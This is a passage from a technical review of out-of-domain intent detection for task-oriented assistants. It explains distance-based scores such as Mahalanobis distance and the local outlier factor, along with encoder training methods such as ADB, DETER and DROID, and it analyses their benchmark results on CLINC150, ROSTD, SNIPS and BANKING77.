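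Euclidean distance treats every direction in the embedding space alike. Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the training examples vary in each direction. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, use the common form, which measures from the centre of the nearest intent:

d(q) = min over c of (q − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (q − μ_c)

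The vector μ_c is the average embedding of intent c. The covariance matrix Σ measures how far examples typically are from their own intent's average in each direction, and which dimensions tend to vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks differences in directions where examples vary a lot and enlarges them where examples hardly vary.

Suppose an intent has its centre at (0, 0), and its examples have a variance of 4 along the first dimension and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation. The queries (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the centre. By the formula above, the first scores 2² / 4 = 1 and the second 2² / 0.25 = 16. The second scores higher because ordinary phrasings of this intent often lie 2 or more units from the centre along the first dimension, but almost never along the second.

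Correlations between dimensions also affect the score. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the query (1, 1) scores 1.1 and (1, −1) scores 10. The multi-cluster detector by Xu and colleagues uses a simplified version that keeps only the variance of each dimension, so it would give both queries the same score.

Podolskiy and colleagues also investigated why the method works. They fine-tuned RoBERTa as an ordinary intent classifier on CLINC150 and found that the centres of the 150 intents were nearly at right angles to one another in the embedding space, with an average cosine of 0. Examples lay close to their own centre, with an average cosine of 0.96. In-scope queries therefore occupied only about 150 of the several hundred available directions and barely varied in the rest. OOD queries had noticeable components in those remaining directions, and dividing by the tiny in-scope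 variances made their scores large. RoBERTa without fine-tuning did not show this pattern.

This also explains how the method fails when training data is scarce. A covariance matrix computed from n examples can describe variation in at most n − 1 directions. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) uses ROSTD, a dataset of requests about alarms, reminders and weather. Five examples for each of its 12 intents give 60 examples in a space of 768 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, ignores every direction in which the examples don't vary.

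In the two-dimensional example, if the few available examples happened to share the same second number, its variance would be 0 instead of 0.25. With a pseudoinverse, the query (0, 2) would then get a distance of 0, as if it were a perfect match. The detector would ignore differences in exactly the directions where Podolskiy and colleagues found most of the evidence.

Talur and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the encoder trained on five examples per intent and computing the covariance from all 30,000 training queries. AUROC rose from 85.0% to 98.9%, and most of the improvement came with the first 400 queries. Developers with five examples per intent don't have those queries, so the practical remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the matrix with a simple one:

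Σ′ = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average variance over all dimensions, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small number, 0.1 in their experiments. Variances of 4 and 0 become 3.8 and 0.2, so the query (0, 2) now scores 20 and (2, 0) scores about 1.

With five examples per intent, shrinkage raised AUROC from 85.1% to 94.4% on ROSTD but only from 94.3% to 94.8% on CLINC150, where 150 intents already supply 750 examples. Softmax confidence reached 92.1% on ROSTD and 94.1% on CLINC150. The plain Mahalanobis formula is therefore a poor choice for a small new assistant with a few dozen examples, and even with shrinkage it is only modestly better than softmax.

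### Local outlier factor, entropy and principal components

Some intents have tightly packed examples and others have scattered ones, so the same distance can be suspicious near one intent and normal near another. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the query's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss* (Lin and Xu, 2019) applied it to intents in three steps:

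reach(A, B) = max(k-dist(B), d(A, B))

lrd(A) = k / Σ_B reach(A, B)

LOF(A) = (1/k) Σ_B lrd(B) / lrd(A)

The sums run over the k nearest neighbours B of point A, and k-dist(B) is the distance from B to its own kth nearest neighbour. The first step sets a minimum distance so that very close points don't distort the result. The second gives a local density, which is high when the neighbours are near. The third divides the neighbours' average density by A's, so a score near 1 is normal and a much higher one suggests an outlier.

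Suppose three training examples lie on a line, one unit apart, and a query lies four units beyond the last of them. With k = 2 neighbors, the query's local outlier factor (LOF) is 2.6. If the examples are instead four units apart and the query is still four units beyond the last, its LOF is 1.2.

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the supported intents:

H(q) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

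Owen and colleagues compute entropy from an adjusted softmax on the bi-encoder's output. Unlike the maximum probability, entropy takes every intent into account. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04, although the maximum probability is 0.5 in both cases. Like softmax confidence, entropy has trouble with supported queries that could belong to either of two intents.

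The last three versions apply principal component analysis (PCA) before computing the cosine, Euclidean or entropy score. PCA finds the directions in which the training embeddings vary most and re-expresses each embedding in terms of those directions:

z = Wᵀ(x − m)

The vector m is the average training embedding, and the columns of W are the directions that the detector keeps. Dropping the other directions gives the vectors fewer dimensions and may remove noise. It could also remove useful evidence, because Podolskiy and colleagues found that OOD queries stood out in the low-variance directions, which PCA discards first.

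### Results on CLINC150

The next table shows how the eight detectors performed on CLINC150's own OOD queries. None was trained on OOD examples, but Owen and colleagues used OOD examples from the validation set to choose the threshold for F1.

| Bi-encoder score | F1 | FPR@95 | AUPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 84.9% | 6.2% | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Euclidean | 83.6% | 6.0% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
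| Mahalanobis | 83.9% | 4.6% | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| Entropy | 83.3% | 5.9% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| PCA, then cosine | 83.1% | 5.8% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| PCA, then Euclidean | 84.8% | 5.6% | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| PCA, then entropy | 84.9% | 5.8% | 94.7% | 98.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 65.6% | 9.0% | 89.6% | 97.6% |

All the scores except LOF perform similarly. Mahalanobis distance is slightly ahead on every measure that doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, and using PCA makes little difference. The differences in F1 are small enough to be noise, especially since Owen and colleagues report a single figure per detector, with no spread between training runs.

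Podolskiy and colleagues, by contrast, found that Mahalanobis distance performed much better than Euclidean distance. Their encoder was trained to classify intents, which doesn't require Euclidean distances to be meaningful. Owen and colleagues trained their encoder on cosine similarity, so the covariance matrix probably has less to correct.

The gain also varies between datasets. In *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space*, Xu, He and colleagues (2020) used an older type of network and hid some of the intents. With a quarter of the intents known, Mahalanobis distance raised OOD F1 from 85.6% to 89.2% on SNIPS, a small dataset of voice commands. On CLINC150 the gain was at most 0.6 points, and on a dataset of flight enquiries Euclidean distance was sometimes better.

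### How much of the gain comes from the encoder

In the same study, softmax confidence on BERT had an F1 of 44.7% and an AUROC of 80.9%, both much lower than the bi-encoder's. The two detectors differ in encoder, score and training, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these alone. Owen and colleagues also ran the older scores on MPNet and on the Universal Sentence Encoder, an earlier sentence encoder from Google, which makes it possible to separate these effects. The table gives AUROC.

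| Score | BERT | Universal Sentence Encoder | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.9% | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 88.4% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| Euclidean distance to the nearest class | 89.8% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Euclidean distance after training on pairs | – | – | 98.6% |

With softmax scoring, replacing BERT with MPNet adds 9.6 points. Switching from softmax to distance then adds 6.3 points, and training on pairs adds another 1.8. If the switch to distance comes first, it adds 8.9 points and the new encoder adds 7.0, so the two changes matter about equally. The Universal Sentence Encoder comes close to MPNet in every row that includes both, which suggests that the most important thing about the encoder is that it was trained on whole sentences.

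Training on pairs adds only 1.8 points, but it lowers FPR@95 from 13.7% to 6.0%. On CLINC150's test set, that means about 350 fewer supported queries are refused. Training on pairs also helps LOF, lowering its FPR@95 from 23.0% on the original MPNet embeddings to 9.0%.

Softmax on BERT is also a weak baseline here. Owen and colleagues describe BERT as a feature extractor with a small classifier on top, so they probably did not fine-tune it. In the study by Podolskiy and colleagues, softmax confidence from a classifier that only counts words had an AUROC of 91.5% on CLINC150, well above the 80.9% for BERT. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 97.1% and an FPR@95 of 11.6% with softmax, and 98.4% and 6.8% with Mahalanobis distance. The best bi-encoder's AUROC of 98.8% and FPR@95 of 4.6% are a real but much smaller improvement over these figures.

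### Why an AUROC near 99% can go with an F1 near 85%

CLINC150 has 4,500 in-scope test queries and only 1,000 OOD ones. At an AUROC of 98.6%, an OOD query still ranks below an average of 63 in-scope queries (1.4%). AUROC doesn't reflect how much these false alarms lower precision with this imbalance.

When the cosine detector catches 95% of the OOD queries, it also flags 279 in-scope queries (6.2%), for a precision of 77% and an F1 of 85%. When it catches 90%, it flags 135 in-scope queries (3.0%), for a precision of 87% and an F1 of 88%.

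The reported F1 of 84.9% is lower than that 88%, so the threshold from the validation set was not the best one for the test set. Owen and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, another measure calculated from the four counts in the error table. Together with F1, it implies that the cosine detector had a recall of about 78% and a precision of about 93%, assuming the standard test set. (The only other solution has the detector catching practically every OOD query, which is not credible given the mislabelled ones.)

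The likely cause is again the validation set, which has 100 OOD queries and 3,000 in-scope ones. Catching 90% of the OOD queries there at a false-positive rate of 3.0% produces 90 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, for an F1 of 64%. A stricter rule that catches 78% at a false-positive rate of 1.2% has an F1 of about 73%, so it scores higher on the validation set but then misses too many OOD queries on the test set. The Mahalanobis detector seems to have had the same problem, since its figures imply a recall of about 75%. At 90% recall, its F1 would have been 90%, the best in the study.

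Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, likewise question how useful distance-based detectors are once someone has to set a threshold, despite their excellent AUROC. In an extreme case from Owen and colleagues' results, on a version of ROSTD with only three intents, the bi-encoder with LOF had an AUROC of 94.5% but an F1 of zero, so it caught no OOD queries at the threshold from the validation set.

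A threshold can also become unsuitable as an assistant gains intents. Talur and colleagues trained detectors on subsets of CLINC150's intents and measured how far OOD queries were from the nearest intent. Going from 3 intents to 20 reduced the minimum distance by 20%, and with all 150 intents the average distance was 37% lower. A threshold that worked for the small assistant would accept many more OOD queries in the large one.

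### When OOD examples are available for training

Owen and colleagues also trained several of the older detectors with OOD examples, but not the bi-encoders. The effect depended heavily on the dataset, as the table shows for two detectors that use MPNet.

| Dataset | Detector | OOD examples in training | F1 | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Softmax | No | 64.0% | 30.5% | 90.5% |
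| CLINC150 | Softmax | Yes | 64.1% | 27.4% | 94.3% |
| CLINC150 | Bi-encoder, Mahalanobis | No | 83.9% | 4.6% | 98.8% |
| ROSTD, three intents | Softmax | No | 25.0% | 91.8% | 70.1% |
| ROSTD, three intents | Softmax | Yes | 99.7% | 0.1% | 100.0% |
| ROSTD, three intents | Bi-encoder, Mahalanobis | No | 99.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SNIPS | Softmax | No | 30.5% | 92.9% | 68.2% |
| SNIPS | Softmax | Yes | 88.0% | 3.9% | 99.3% |
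| SNIPS | Bi-encoder, Mahalanobis | No | 83.7% | 43.2% | 95.0% |

In SNIPS, the OOD queries used for training and testing come from the same few held-out intents. The detector is therefore trained on labelled examples of the intents it must reject, and the task becomes ordinary classification. ROSTD's OOD queries are mostly subjective, vague or over-emotional remarks, so training on some of them probably helps a detector recognise others. CLINC150's OOD queries have much less in common, and training on OOD examples barely changed the F1 of softmax. It lowered the F1 of DOC, which trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each intent, from 78.8% to 50.1%.

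Owen and colleagues conclude that their detectors beat all the others, including those trained with OOD examples, on every dataset. This holds on CLINC150, but softmax with OOD examples is clearly better on SNIPS and marginally better by F1 on ROSTD. Even without OOD examples, plain Euclidean distance on MPNet had the highest AUROC on SNIPS (96.5%) and came first by several measures on Yellow.ai's own data.

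The results on ROSTD and SNIPS need some caution for other reasons too. On ROSTD, the AUROC of softmax on MPNet rose from 70.1% to 92.8% when Owen and colleagues kept the classifier weights that did best on the validation set, and Podolskiy and colleagues got 99.2% with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. On SNIPS, results depend on which intents are held out. For example, "search for a screening event" and "search for a creative work" are easy to confuse, so a split is much harder when it keeps one as a known intent and holds out the other. RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR@95 of 12.3% across splits, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points.

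Training on OOD examples can also make a classifier worse at recognizing supported intents. Xu, He and colleagues compared their Mahalanobis detector with a classifier that treats OOD as an extra class, in a setting where half of the intents were known. Doubling the classifier's OOD training examples from 2,000 to 4,000 raised its F1 on OOD queries from 67.7% to 77.7% but lowered its average F1 on supported intents from 64.6% to 44.9%. The Mahalanobis detector, which used none of these examples, scored 84% on OOD queries and 80.1% on supported intents.

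A system can also use OOD examples without training on them. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) describes a question-answering system that stores one set of valid queries and another of invalid ones, and compares each new query with both. The system processes the query if it is similar enough to the valid set and otherwise rejects it. Developers can handle a newly discovered kind of unsupported request by storing a few examples of it. According to the paper, however, the main difficulty is still choosing the similarity threshold.

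### Newer and larger encoders

A newer or larger language model isn't always a better encoder for this task. Xu and colleagues first built their 2026 multi-cluster detector on SmolLM, a generative language model with 135 million parameters. When they replaced it in the detection step with MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, OOD F1 rose from 78.7% to 92.0% with half of CLINC150's intents known. MiniLM probably did better because it was trained on sentence similarity, while SmolLM was trained to predict the next word.

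Much larger language models can do well without such training. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested models with up to 65 billion parameters, using cosine distance as the score. Models of every size detected far-OOD inputs almost perfectly without fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to embeddings that spread out in all directions, whereas those of BERT-like models lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences have similar directions. For near-OOD inputs, only the 65-billion-parameter model performed satisfactorily without fine-tuning.

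Newer embedding models have been tested more broadly, but mostly on text other than dialogue. *Text-ADBench* (2025) compares embeddings from BERT, Llama 3, Mistral and several OpenAI models for detecting unusual texts, using news, social media posts and scientific publications. Such results may not carry over to dialogue systems, because a text can be unusual in its style as well as its meaning.

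In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) averaged the vectors of all words from all layers of RoBERTa, instead of using the usual single vector from the last layer, and scored the result with Mahalanobis distance. For a model trained on short film reviews, AUROC in detecting reviews from another film site rose from 69.9% to 97.6%. On CLINC150, where OOD and in-scope queries are written in the same style, it rose only from 97.6% to 97.9%.

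Most of the remaining errors on CLINC150 involve queries that are close in meaning to a supported intent. Podolskiy and colleagues found that their detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because the assistant has an intent for sending texts. It also matched a question about an actress's age to the intent for asking how old the assistant is. Both queries are close to the training examples, so no distance formula can reject them without also rejecting supported queries at the same distance.

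## Training the sentence encoder to separate unsupported queries

A distance score can reject a query that lies close to the training examples only if the encoder learns to put that query somewhere else. Ordinary training gives the encoder little reason to do so. Most intent classifiers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one training query is

loss = −ln p(correct intent)

This loss depends only on how far the correct intent's raw score leads the others. Suppose a system has two intents, and the two numbers in an embedding serve directly as their raw scores. "How much is my phone bill" has the embedding (5, 0), and "what do I owe for water" has (20, 15). The correct intent leads by 5 in both, so both queries get a probability of 99.3% and a loss of 0.007, although they are 21 units apart. The loss does not pull them together, and an OOD query at (12, 7) would fall between them and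 get the same 99.3% confidence.

Zhang, Norouzian and colleagues (2024), in *A new approach for fine-tuning sentence transformers for intent classification*, argue that cross-entropy tends to scatter in-scope embeddings across the whole space, so they may overlap with OOD embeddings. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, plotted BANKING77 embeddings after ordinary training and saw loose clusters with OOD queries mixed in. The scatter can also be between intents rather than within them. On CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues found tight groups around each intent's centre, but the 150 centres pointed in almost unrelated directions.

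### Adding a reconstruction loss

The 2024 study comes from work on voice assistants for cars, in which a small model in the car handles supported requests and passes the rest to a larger model in the cloud. During training, the researchers attach an auto-encoder to the sentence encoder. This is a small network that squeezes the 768 numbers of an embedding s down to 16 and then tries to rebuild the original 768 from them. The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between s and the rebuilt version r:

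L_AE = (1/d) Σ_k (s_k − r_k)²

The full loss combines this with cross-entropy:

L = (1 − α) L_CE + α L_AE

With α at 0.1, a query with a cross-entropy of 0.2 and a reconstruction loss of 0.5 has a total loss of 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23. The cross-entropy term keeps the intents apart. The reconstruction term penalises embeddings that can't be accurately reconstructed from 16 numbers, which encourages the encoder to keep in-scope queries in a smaller, simpler region. The reconstruction term would be useless on its own, because an encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every sentence the same embedding. That may be why results worsened sharply when α rose above 0.1.

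After training, the researchers throw away the auto-encoder and the softmax layer and score queries by Mahalanobis distance, so the method adds no work at run time. The table compares the method with cross-entropy alone. For AUPR, OOD queries are the positive class.

| Dataset | OOD queries in the test | AUPR, cross-entropy | AUPR, with reconstruction | In-scope accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
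| CLINC150 | The dataset's own | 91.6% | 91.8% | 95.8%, 95.8% |
| StackOverflow (question titles) | Hidden classes | 82.2% | 84.9% | 91.2%, 90.9% |
| MTOP (assistant requests) | Requests about timers | 86.9% | 89.9% | 97.0%, 97.0% |
| Car assistant (internal) | Text messages, emails, tweets and others | 95.4% | 96.5% | 96.5%, 96.6% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a 1–4% improvement. That figure is relative and excludes CLINC150, where the gain of 0.2 points is well within the variation between runs. The gains on StackOverflow and MTOP are also smaller than the reported spreads, although the StackOverflow spread partly reflects different choices of hidden classes, which affect both methods. The gain on the car data is the best supported, at 1.1 points against a spread of about 0.5. But most of the OOD text there is nothing like a command to a car, so the result is probably weak evidence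 of performance on near-OOD queries.

They attribute the flat CLINC150 result to its small number of training examples per intent. This may be part of the reason, though MTOP averages only about 170 examples per intent, compared with CLINC150's 100. The extra loss barely changed the CLINC150 embeddings, reducing their total variance by 0.03%, compared with 5% on StackOverflow and 3% on MTOP. On CLINC150, the choice of encoder seems to matter more than the extra loss. This BERT model reached an AUROC of 97.8% with the extra loss, while the RoBERTa model of Podolskiy and colleagues reached 98.4% with plain cross-entropy and the same kind of distance.

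Contrastive training addresses the same problem, but Zhang and colleagues worry that pushing intents apart could move them into regions that OOD queries occupy. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against this concern from CLINC150. Replacing contrastive training with softmax training in the paper's own detector lowered its F1 over all classes by 0.5 to 1.3 points in the test with hidden intents.

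### Mixing known intents to make artificial outliers

None of these losses shows the encoder anything that it should reject. Zhan and colleagues supply such examples without collecting real OOD queries. They take the embeddings of two training queries with different intents and mix them:

h = θ h_β + (1 − θ) h_α

The weight θ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a "transfer money" query is at (4, 0), a "report fraud" query is at (0, 4) and θ is 0.25, the mixed vector is 0.25 × (0, 4) + 0.75 × (4, 0) = (3, 1). The classifier learns to assign this vector, which corresponds to no sentence, to an extra OOD class. Mixing takes almost no compute, so each training batch can contain about 400 mixed vectors alongside 100 real queries.

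Each batch also has about 100 open-domain sentences, from a pool of half a million questions, film reviews and business reviews. BERT and the classifier train together on all three kinds of example, so the encoder can learn to leave room between the intents. At test time, the detector flags a query if the extra class scores highest, so there is no threshold to set.

The next table gives OOD F1 on CLINC150 with hidden intents when the researchers leave out one kind of outlier.

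| Artificial outliers in training | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-domain sentences only | 36.9% | 28.8% | 48.3% |
| Mixed vectors only | 87.8% | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| Both | 92.4% | 90.3% | 86.3% |

When open-domain sentences are the only examples of unsupported queries in training, the detector does worse than one that flags everything, probably because the sentences' style makes them easy to recognize, as with the Wikipedia sentences that Larson and colleagues tried. But adding these sentences to the mixed vectors improves F1 by about five points, perhaps because the mixed vectors don't cover queries that are far from every intent.

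This experiment probably also explains why later papers report much lower scores for the same method. Zhang and colleagues reran the method for their 2022 comparison but describe only the mixed vectors. Their scores with 50% and 75% of intents known are within a point of the middle row, and Rashwan and colleagues list the same scores when they compare DROID with earlier detectors. DROID's lead over the original method in those two settings is therefore about six points, rather than the 12 or 13 in their comparison.

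On BANKING77, accuracy was stable over a wide range of mixed vectors per batch but dropped when the number reached 5,000. Zhan and colleagues suspect that some mixtures fall inside known intents, and the formula makes this likely. With θ at 0.05, the example above gives (3.8, 0.2), which is 0.28 units from a real "transfer money" query. One mixture in ten has a θ at least this close to 0 or 1. At 400 mixtures per batch, about 40 vectors are therefore labeled OOD despite being almost identical to supported queries.

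### Learning a radius for each intent

Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, use no outliers. They first train BERT with cross-entropy, then draw a ball around each intent's centre and learn its radius. A query that falls outside the balls is OOD. The method is known as ADB, and its loss for an intent with centre c and radius Δ is

loss = average over the intent's examples of | ‖z − c‖ − Δ |

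Examples outside the ball increase the radius, and examples inside it decrease the radius. If three examples are at distances 1, 2 and 6 from the centre, a radius of 2 gives a loss of (1 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 1.67, while a radius of 6 gives (5 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 3. The loss is therefore lower when the unusual example is left outside. A ball large enough to include it would have a lot of empty space that OOD queries could fall into.

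This loss is an average absolute difference, which is smallest at the median, so the radius that minimizes it leaves half of an intent's training examples outside the ball. ADB must refuse a smaller share of in-scope test queries than that, because it reached 86.3% overall accuracy with 75% of CLINC150's intents known, and a detector that refused half of them could not exceed 71%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may be one reason. If it stays on while the radii are being learned, it scatters the training embeddings and makes the balls larger than necessary for the test queries.

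On CLINC150 with some intents hidden, ADB's OOD F1 was 91.8% when 25% of the intents were known, 88.7% at 50% and 83.9% at 75%. This was far better than the softmax confidence baseline, but part of the lead comes from that baseline's fixed cut-off of 0.5. Classifiers often give unsupported queries a confidence above 0.9, so the baseline accepts many of them.

DA-ADB, the 2022 successor, changes the embeddings before learning the radii. It multiplies each training embedding by

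γ = exp(d₂ − d₁)

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest intent centre and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. A query at distances 1 and 3 gets a factor of 7.4, and one at distances 1 and 1.5 gets only 1.6. The classifier gives shorter vectors lower scores, so training concentrates on the queries that lie between two intents. In a rerun of both methods, this raised OOD F1 by 0.8 to 1.5 points over ADB.

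Zou and colleagues replace the balls with ellipsoids, which can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. Their boundary is similar to a Mahalanobis distance with a separate learned matrix for each intent. They also tested balls of fixed size, each just large enough to hold a chosen share of its intent's training examples. The table shows F1 averaged over all classes, including the OOD class, on CLINC150 with hidden intents.

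| Boundary | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball holding 80% of training examples | 72.3% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Ball holding 90% | 79.3% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| Ball holding 97.5% | 83.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Ball holding 100% | 80.1% | 86.6% | 89.3% |
| ADB | 79.2% | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| Learned ellipsoid | 84.5% | 88.6% | 90.2% |

Small balls cause many supported queries to be rejected and perform poorly in every setting. The best size depends on how common OOD queries are. Leaving the most unusual 2.5% of training examples outside the balls helps when OOD queries make up 80% of the test, but keeping every example inside works better when they make up 41%. Like any threshold, a learned radius can't account for how common OOD queries will be, because the loss is computed only from in-scope examples.

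Much of the improvement over ADB when 25% of intents are known doesn't require ellipsoids. Balls of the right size score 83.2%, although that size has to be known, and they probably also benefit from the contrastive embeddings. The ellipsoids need artificial outliers, since each has a 768 × 768 matrix, or about 590,000 numbers, to fit to roughly 100 training queries. When Zou and colleagues trained the ellipsoids with ADB's loss instead of their own, which uses mixtures of three known intents as outliers, F1 with 25% of intents known fell to 37.4%.

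### DETER and DROID

DROID, which scores highest on CLINC150 with hidden intents, combines artificial outliers with a threshold. It extends DETER, which Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) presented in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*. While learning the intents, both systems keep their sentence encoders fixed and train only a small classifier on top.

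Two encoders each convert the query into an embedding. The Universal Sentence Encoder produces a general-purpose embedding of 512 numbers, and a denoising auto-encoder based on RoBERTa produces one of 768. Adapting the auto-encoder to a domain requires no intent labels. The researchers damage sentences, for example by deleting words, and train the encoder so that a second network can rebuild the original sentence from the embedding.

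In DROID, five layers reduce each embedding to 256 numbers. A three-layer classifier takes both sets of numbers and outputs a probability for each known intent and for an extra OOD class. Each training pass through the data uses about 500 mixed vectors and 500 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset. The system flags a query as OOD if the OOD class has the highest probability or if no class reaches 0.7.

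The classifier has 1,559,808 trainable parameters, about an eightieth of the 124,645,632 in the model by Zhan and colleagues. Training it therefore takes little compute, but the full system also includes two frozen encoders. Both must process every query, and Rashwan and colleagues acknowledge that they account for most of the response time.

The two papers describe the threshold as tuned without real OOD queries. The DROID paper also says that tuning used only in-scope validation data, but this can't be quite right, because its description of the data shows that the validation set included 221 open-domain questions. The chosen threshold, 0.7, was the one with the highest validation accuracy. On in-scope queries alone, a threshold of 0 would always do at least as well as any other, since raising it can only turn correct answers into refusals, so 0.7 makes sense only if the open-domain questions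 were used. Those questions aren't real OOD queries to an assistant, so the test remains fair in that respect, but the threshold does depend on the choice of outliers.

On CLINC150 with some intents hidden, DETER's OOD F1 was 98.4% when 25% of intents were known, 96.3% at 50% and 92.5% at 75%. DROID's scores were within 0.3 points of these. Neither paper gives results for the original test, in which the system supports all 150 intents.

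The encoder seems to contribute more to these scores than the artificial outliers do. Rashwan and colleagues varied the number of outliers from 10 to 1,000 of each kind, and OOD F1 on CLINC150 and BANKING77 was typically 95–98% even with few outliers. On BANKING77 with 25% of intents known, Zawbaa and colleagues got an OOD F1 of 97.9% with a denoising encoder adapted to CLINC150 text and 89.8% with the original RoBERTa. Adapting the encoder to technical questions or scientific papers was no better than using the original.

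It makes sense that training on requests to an assistant helps an encoder, but the training text here may also have contained test queries. Zawbaa and colleagues say they adapted the encoder on the CLINC150 dataset without labels and mention no exclusions, so the text may have included CLINC150's hidden intents and its 1,200 OOD queries. The researchers also added those 1,200 queries to the BANKING77 test, where they make up about a third of the OOD queries in this setting.

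The added queries also make DETER's lead on BANKING77 hard to interpret. With 75% of intents known, DETER scores 93.3% and DA-ADB 69.4%, a gap of 24 points. The DA-ADB figure matches the one in its own paper, where the test had 760 OOD queries, all from hidden banking intents. DETER's test had 1,960, most of them unrelated to banking. On CLINC150, where both methods were tested on the same queries, the gap in the same setting is 6.5 points.

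The DETER paper also reports two different sets of results for CLINC150 with 25% of intents known, and it does not explain the difference. The main results are an OOD F1 of 98.4% and an average F1 on known intents of 92.2%. A side experiment on class weights gives a best OOD F1 of 94.3%, with an average F1 on known intents of 82.1%. The training settings may have differed, but the lower scores are only slightly better than DA-ADB's 93.2% and 79.6%.

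### What artificial outliers leave out

By training on mixed vectors, a classifier can learn that queries between known intents aren't necessarily supported. This is useful for hidden intents, many of which share a domain with several known ones and may well lie between them. But mixtures stay within the space that the known intents already span. Suppose every in-scope embedding has three numbers and the third is always 0, as in (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). Every mixture then has a third number of 0 too. An OOD query at (2, 1, 3) stands out mainly by its third number, but the classifier has never trained on a mixture where that number isn't 0. Podolskiy and colleagues found that OOD queries on CLINC150 stand out in directions like this. A Mahalanobis distance would give the example query a very high score, while a classifier with an extra class trained on mixtures might accept it as supported.

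A classifier trained on mixtures of "bill balance" and "report fraud" queries doesn't learn to tell "how much" from "when", so it can still mistake a near-OOD query, such as a question about a due date, for "bill balance". It can learn that distinction from written examples, such as hard negatives generated by ChatGPT.

Zhang and colleagues doubt in their DA-ADB paper that artificial outliers follow the same distribution as real ones. The 2024 auto-encoder study argues that training on outliers works only when the OOD queries in the test resemble them. It cites a proof that no method can learn to detect OOD inputs in general without some assumptions about those inputs. The CLINC150 results show that the resemblance can be close enough for a benchmark. However, they don't establish how well mixed vectors represent real unsupported requests, because most of the OOD queries in the 25% and 50%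 settings belong to neatly defined intents.

### The cost to supported queries

Most of these papers don't report how many in-scope queries their detectors reject. They give the average F1 on the known intents, which also falls when the detector accepts OOD queries. With 25% of CLINC150's intents known, each known intent has 30 test queries. If a detector classifies all of these correctly but accepts 10% of the OOD queries, each known intent receives an average of 12 wrong queries, and F1 is 83%. If it accepts only 5%, F1 rises to 91%, even though it handles in-scope queries the same way.

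| Method | Known F1, 25% known | Known F1, 50% known | Known F1, 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADB | 76.8% | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| DA-ADB | 79.6% | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| Mixed vectors and open-domain sentences | 80.4% | 86.5% | 89.5% |
| DETER | 92.2% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| DROID | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

The last column best shows performance on supported queries, because fewer OOD queries can lower the score. In that setting, Zhan and colleagues also tested a softmax-trained encoder with the local outlier factor. It scored 89.6% on known intents, almost the same as their own method, but its OOD F1 was three points lower. Artificial outliers therefore seem to have improved OOD detection with little or no loss on known intents.

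With the reconstruction loss, accuracy on CLINC150 stayed at 95.8%, so the encoder still separates the intents. The researchers measured this accuracy by assigning every in-scope query to its nearest intent without applying the threshold. It therefore doesn't account for in-scope queries that the threshold would reject.

The published figures only loosely constrain the share of in-scope queries each system refuses. With 75% of intents known, DA-ADB's overall accuracy of 87.4% and OOD F1 of 86.0% are consistent with refusing anywhere from almost none of these queries to about 17% of them. DROID's OOD F1 of 92.5% in the same setting is consistent with refusing up to about 11%.

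## Choosing the threshold by the cost of each error

Accepting an OOD query is a miss, and refusing an in-scope query is a false alarm. Whether a false-alarm rate of 10% is acceptable depends on how a refusal affects the user and how many wrong answers the detector prevents. F1 isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't account for the consequences of an error.

### Which error is worse

Larson and colleagues consider misses worse than false alarms because a miss gives the user a completely wrong answer. After a false alarm, the fallback message prompts the user to try again or explains what the system supports. The difference in harm is greater when the system also takes actions. A customer who asks to cancel a transfer and gets a second one temporarily loses money and has to call the bank, while a customer the assistant wrongly refuses may lose only a few seconds.

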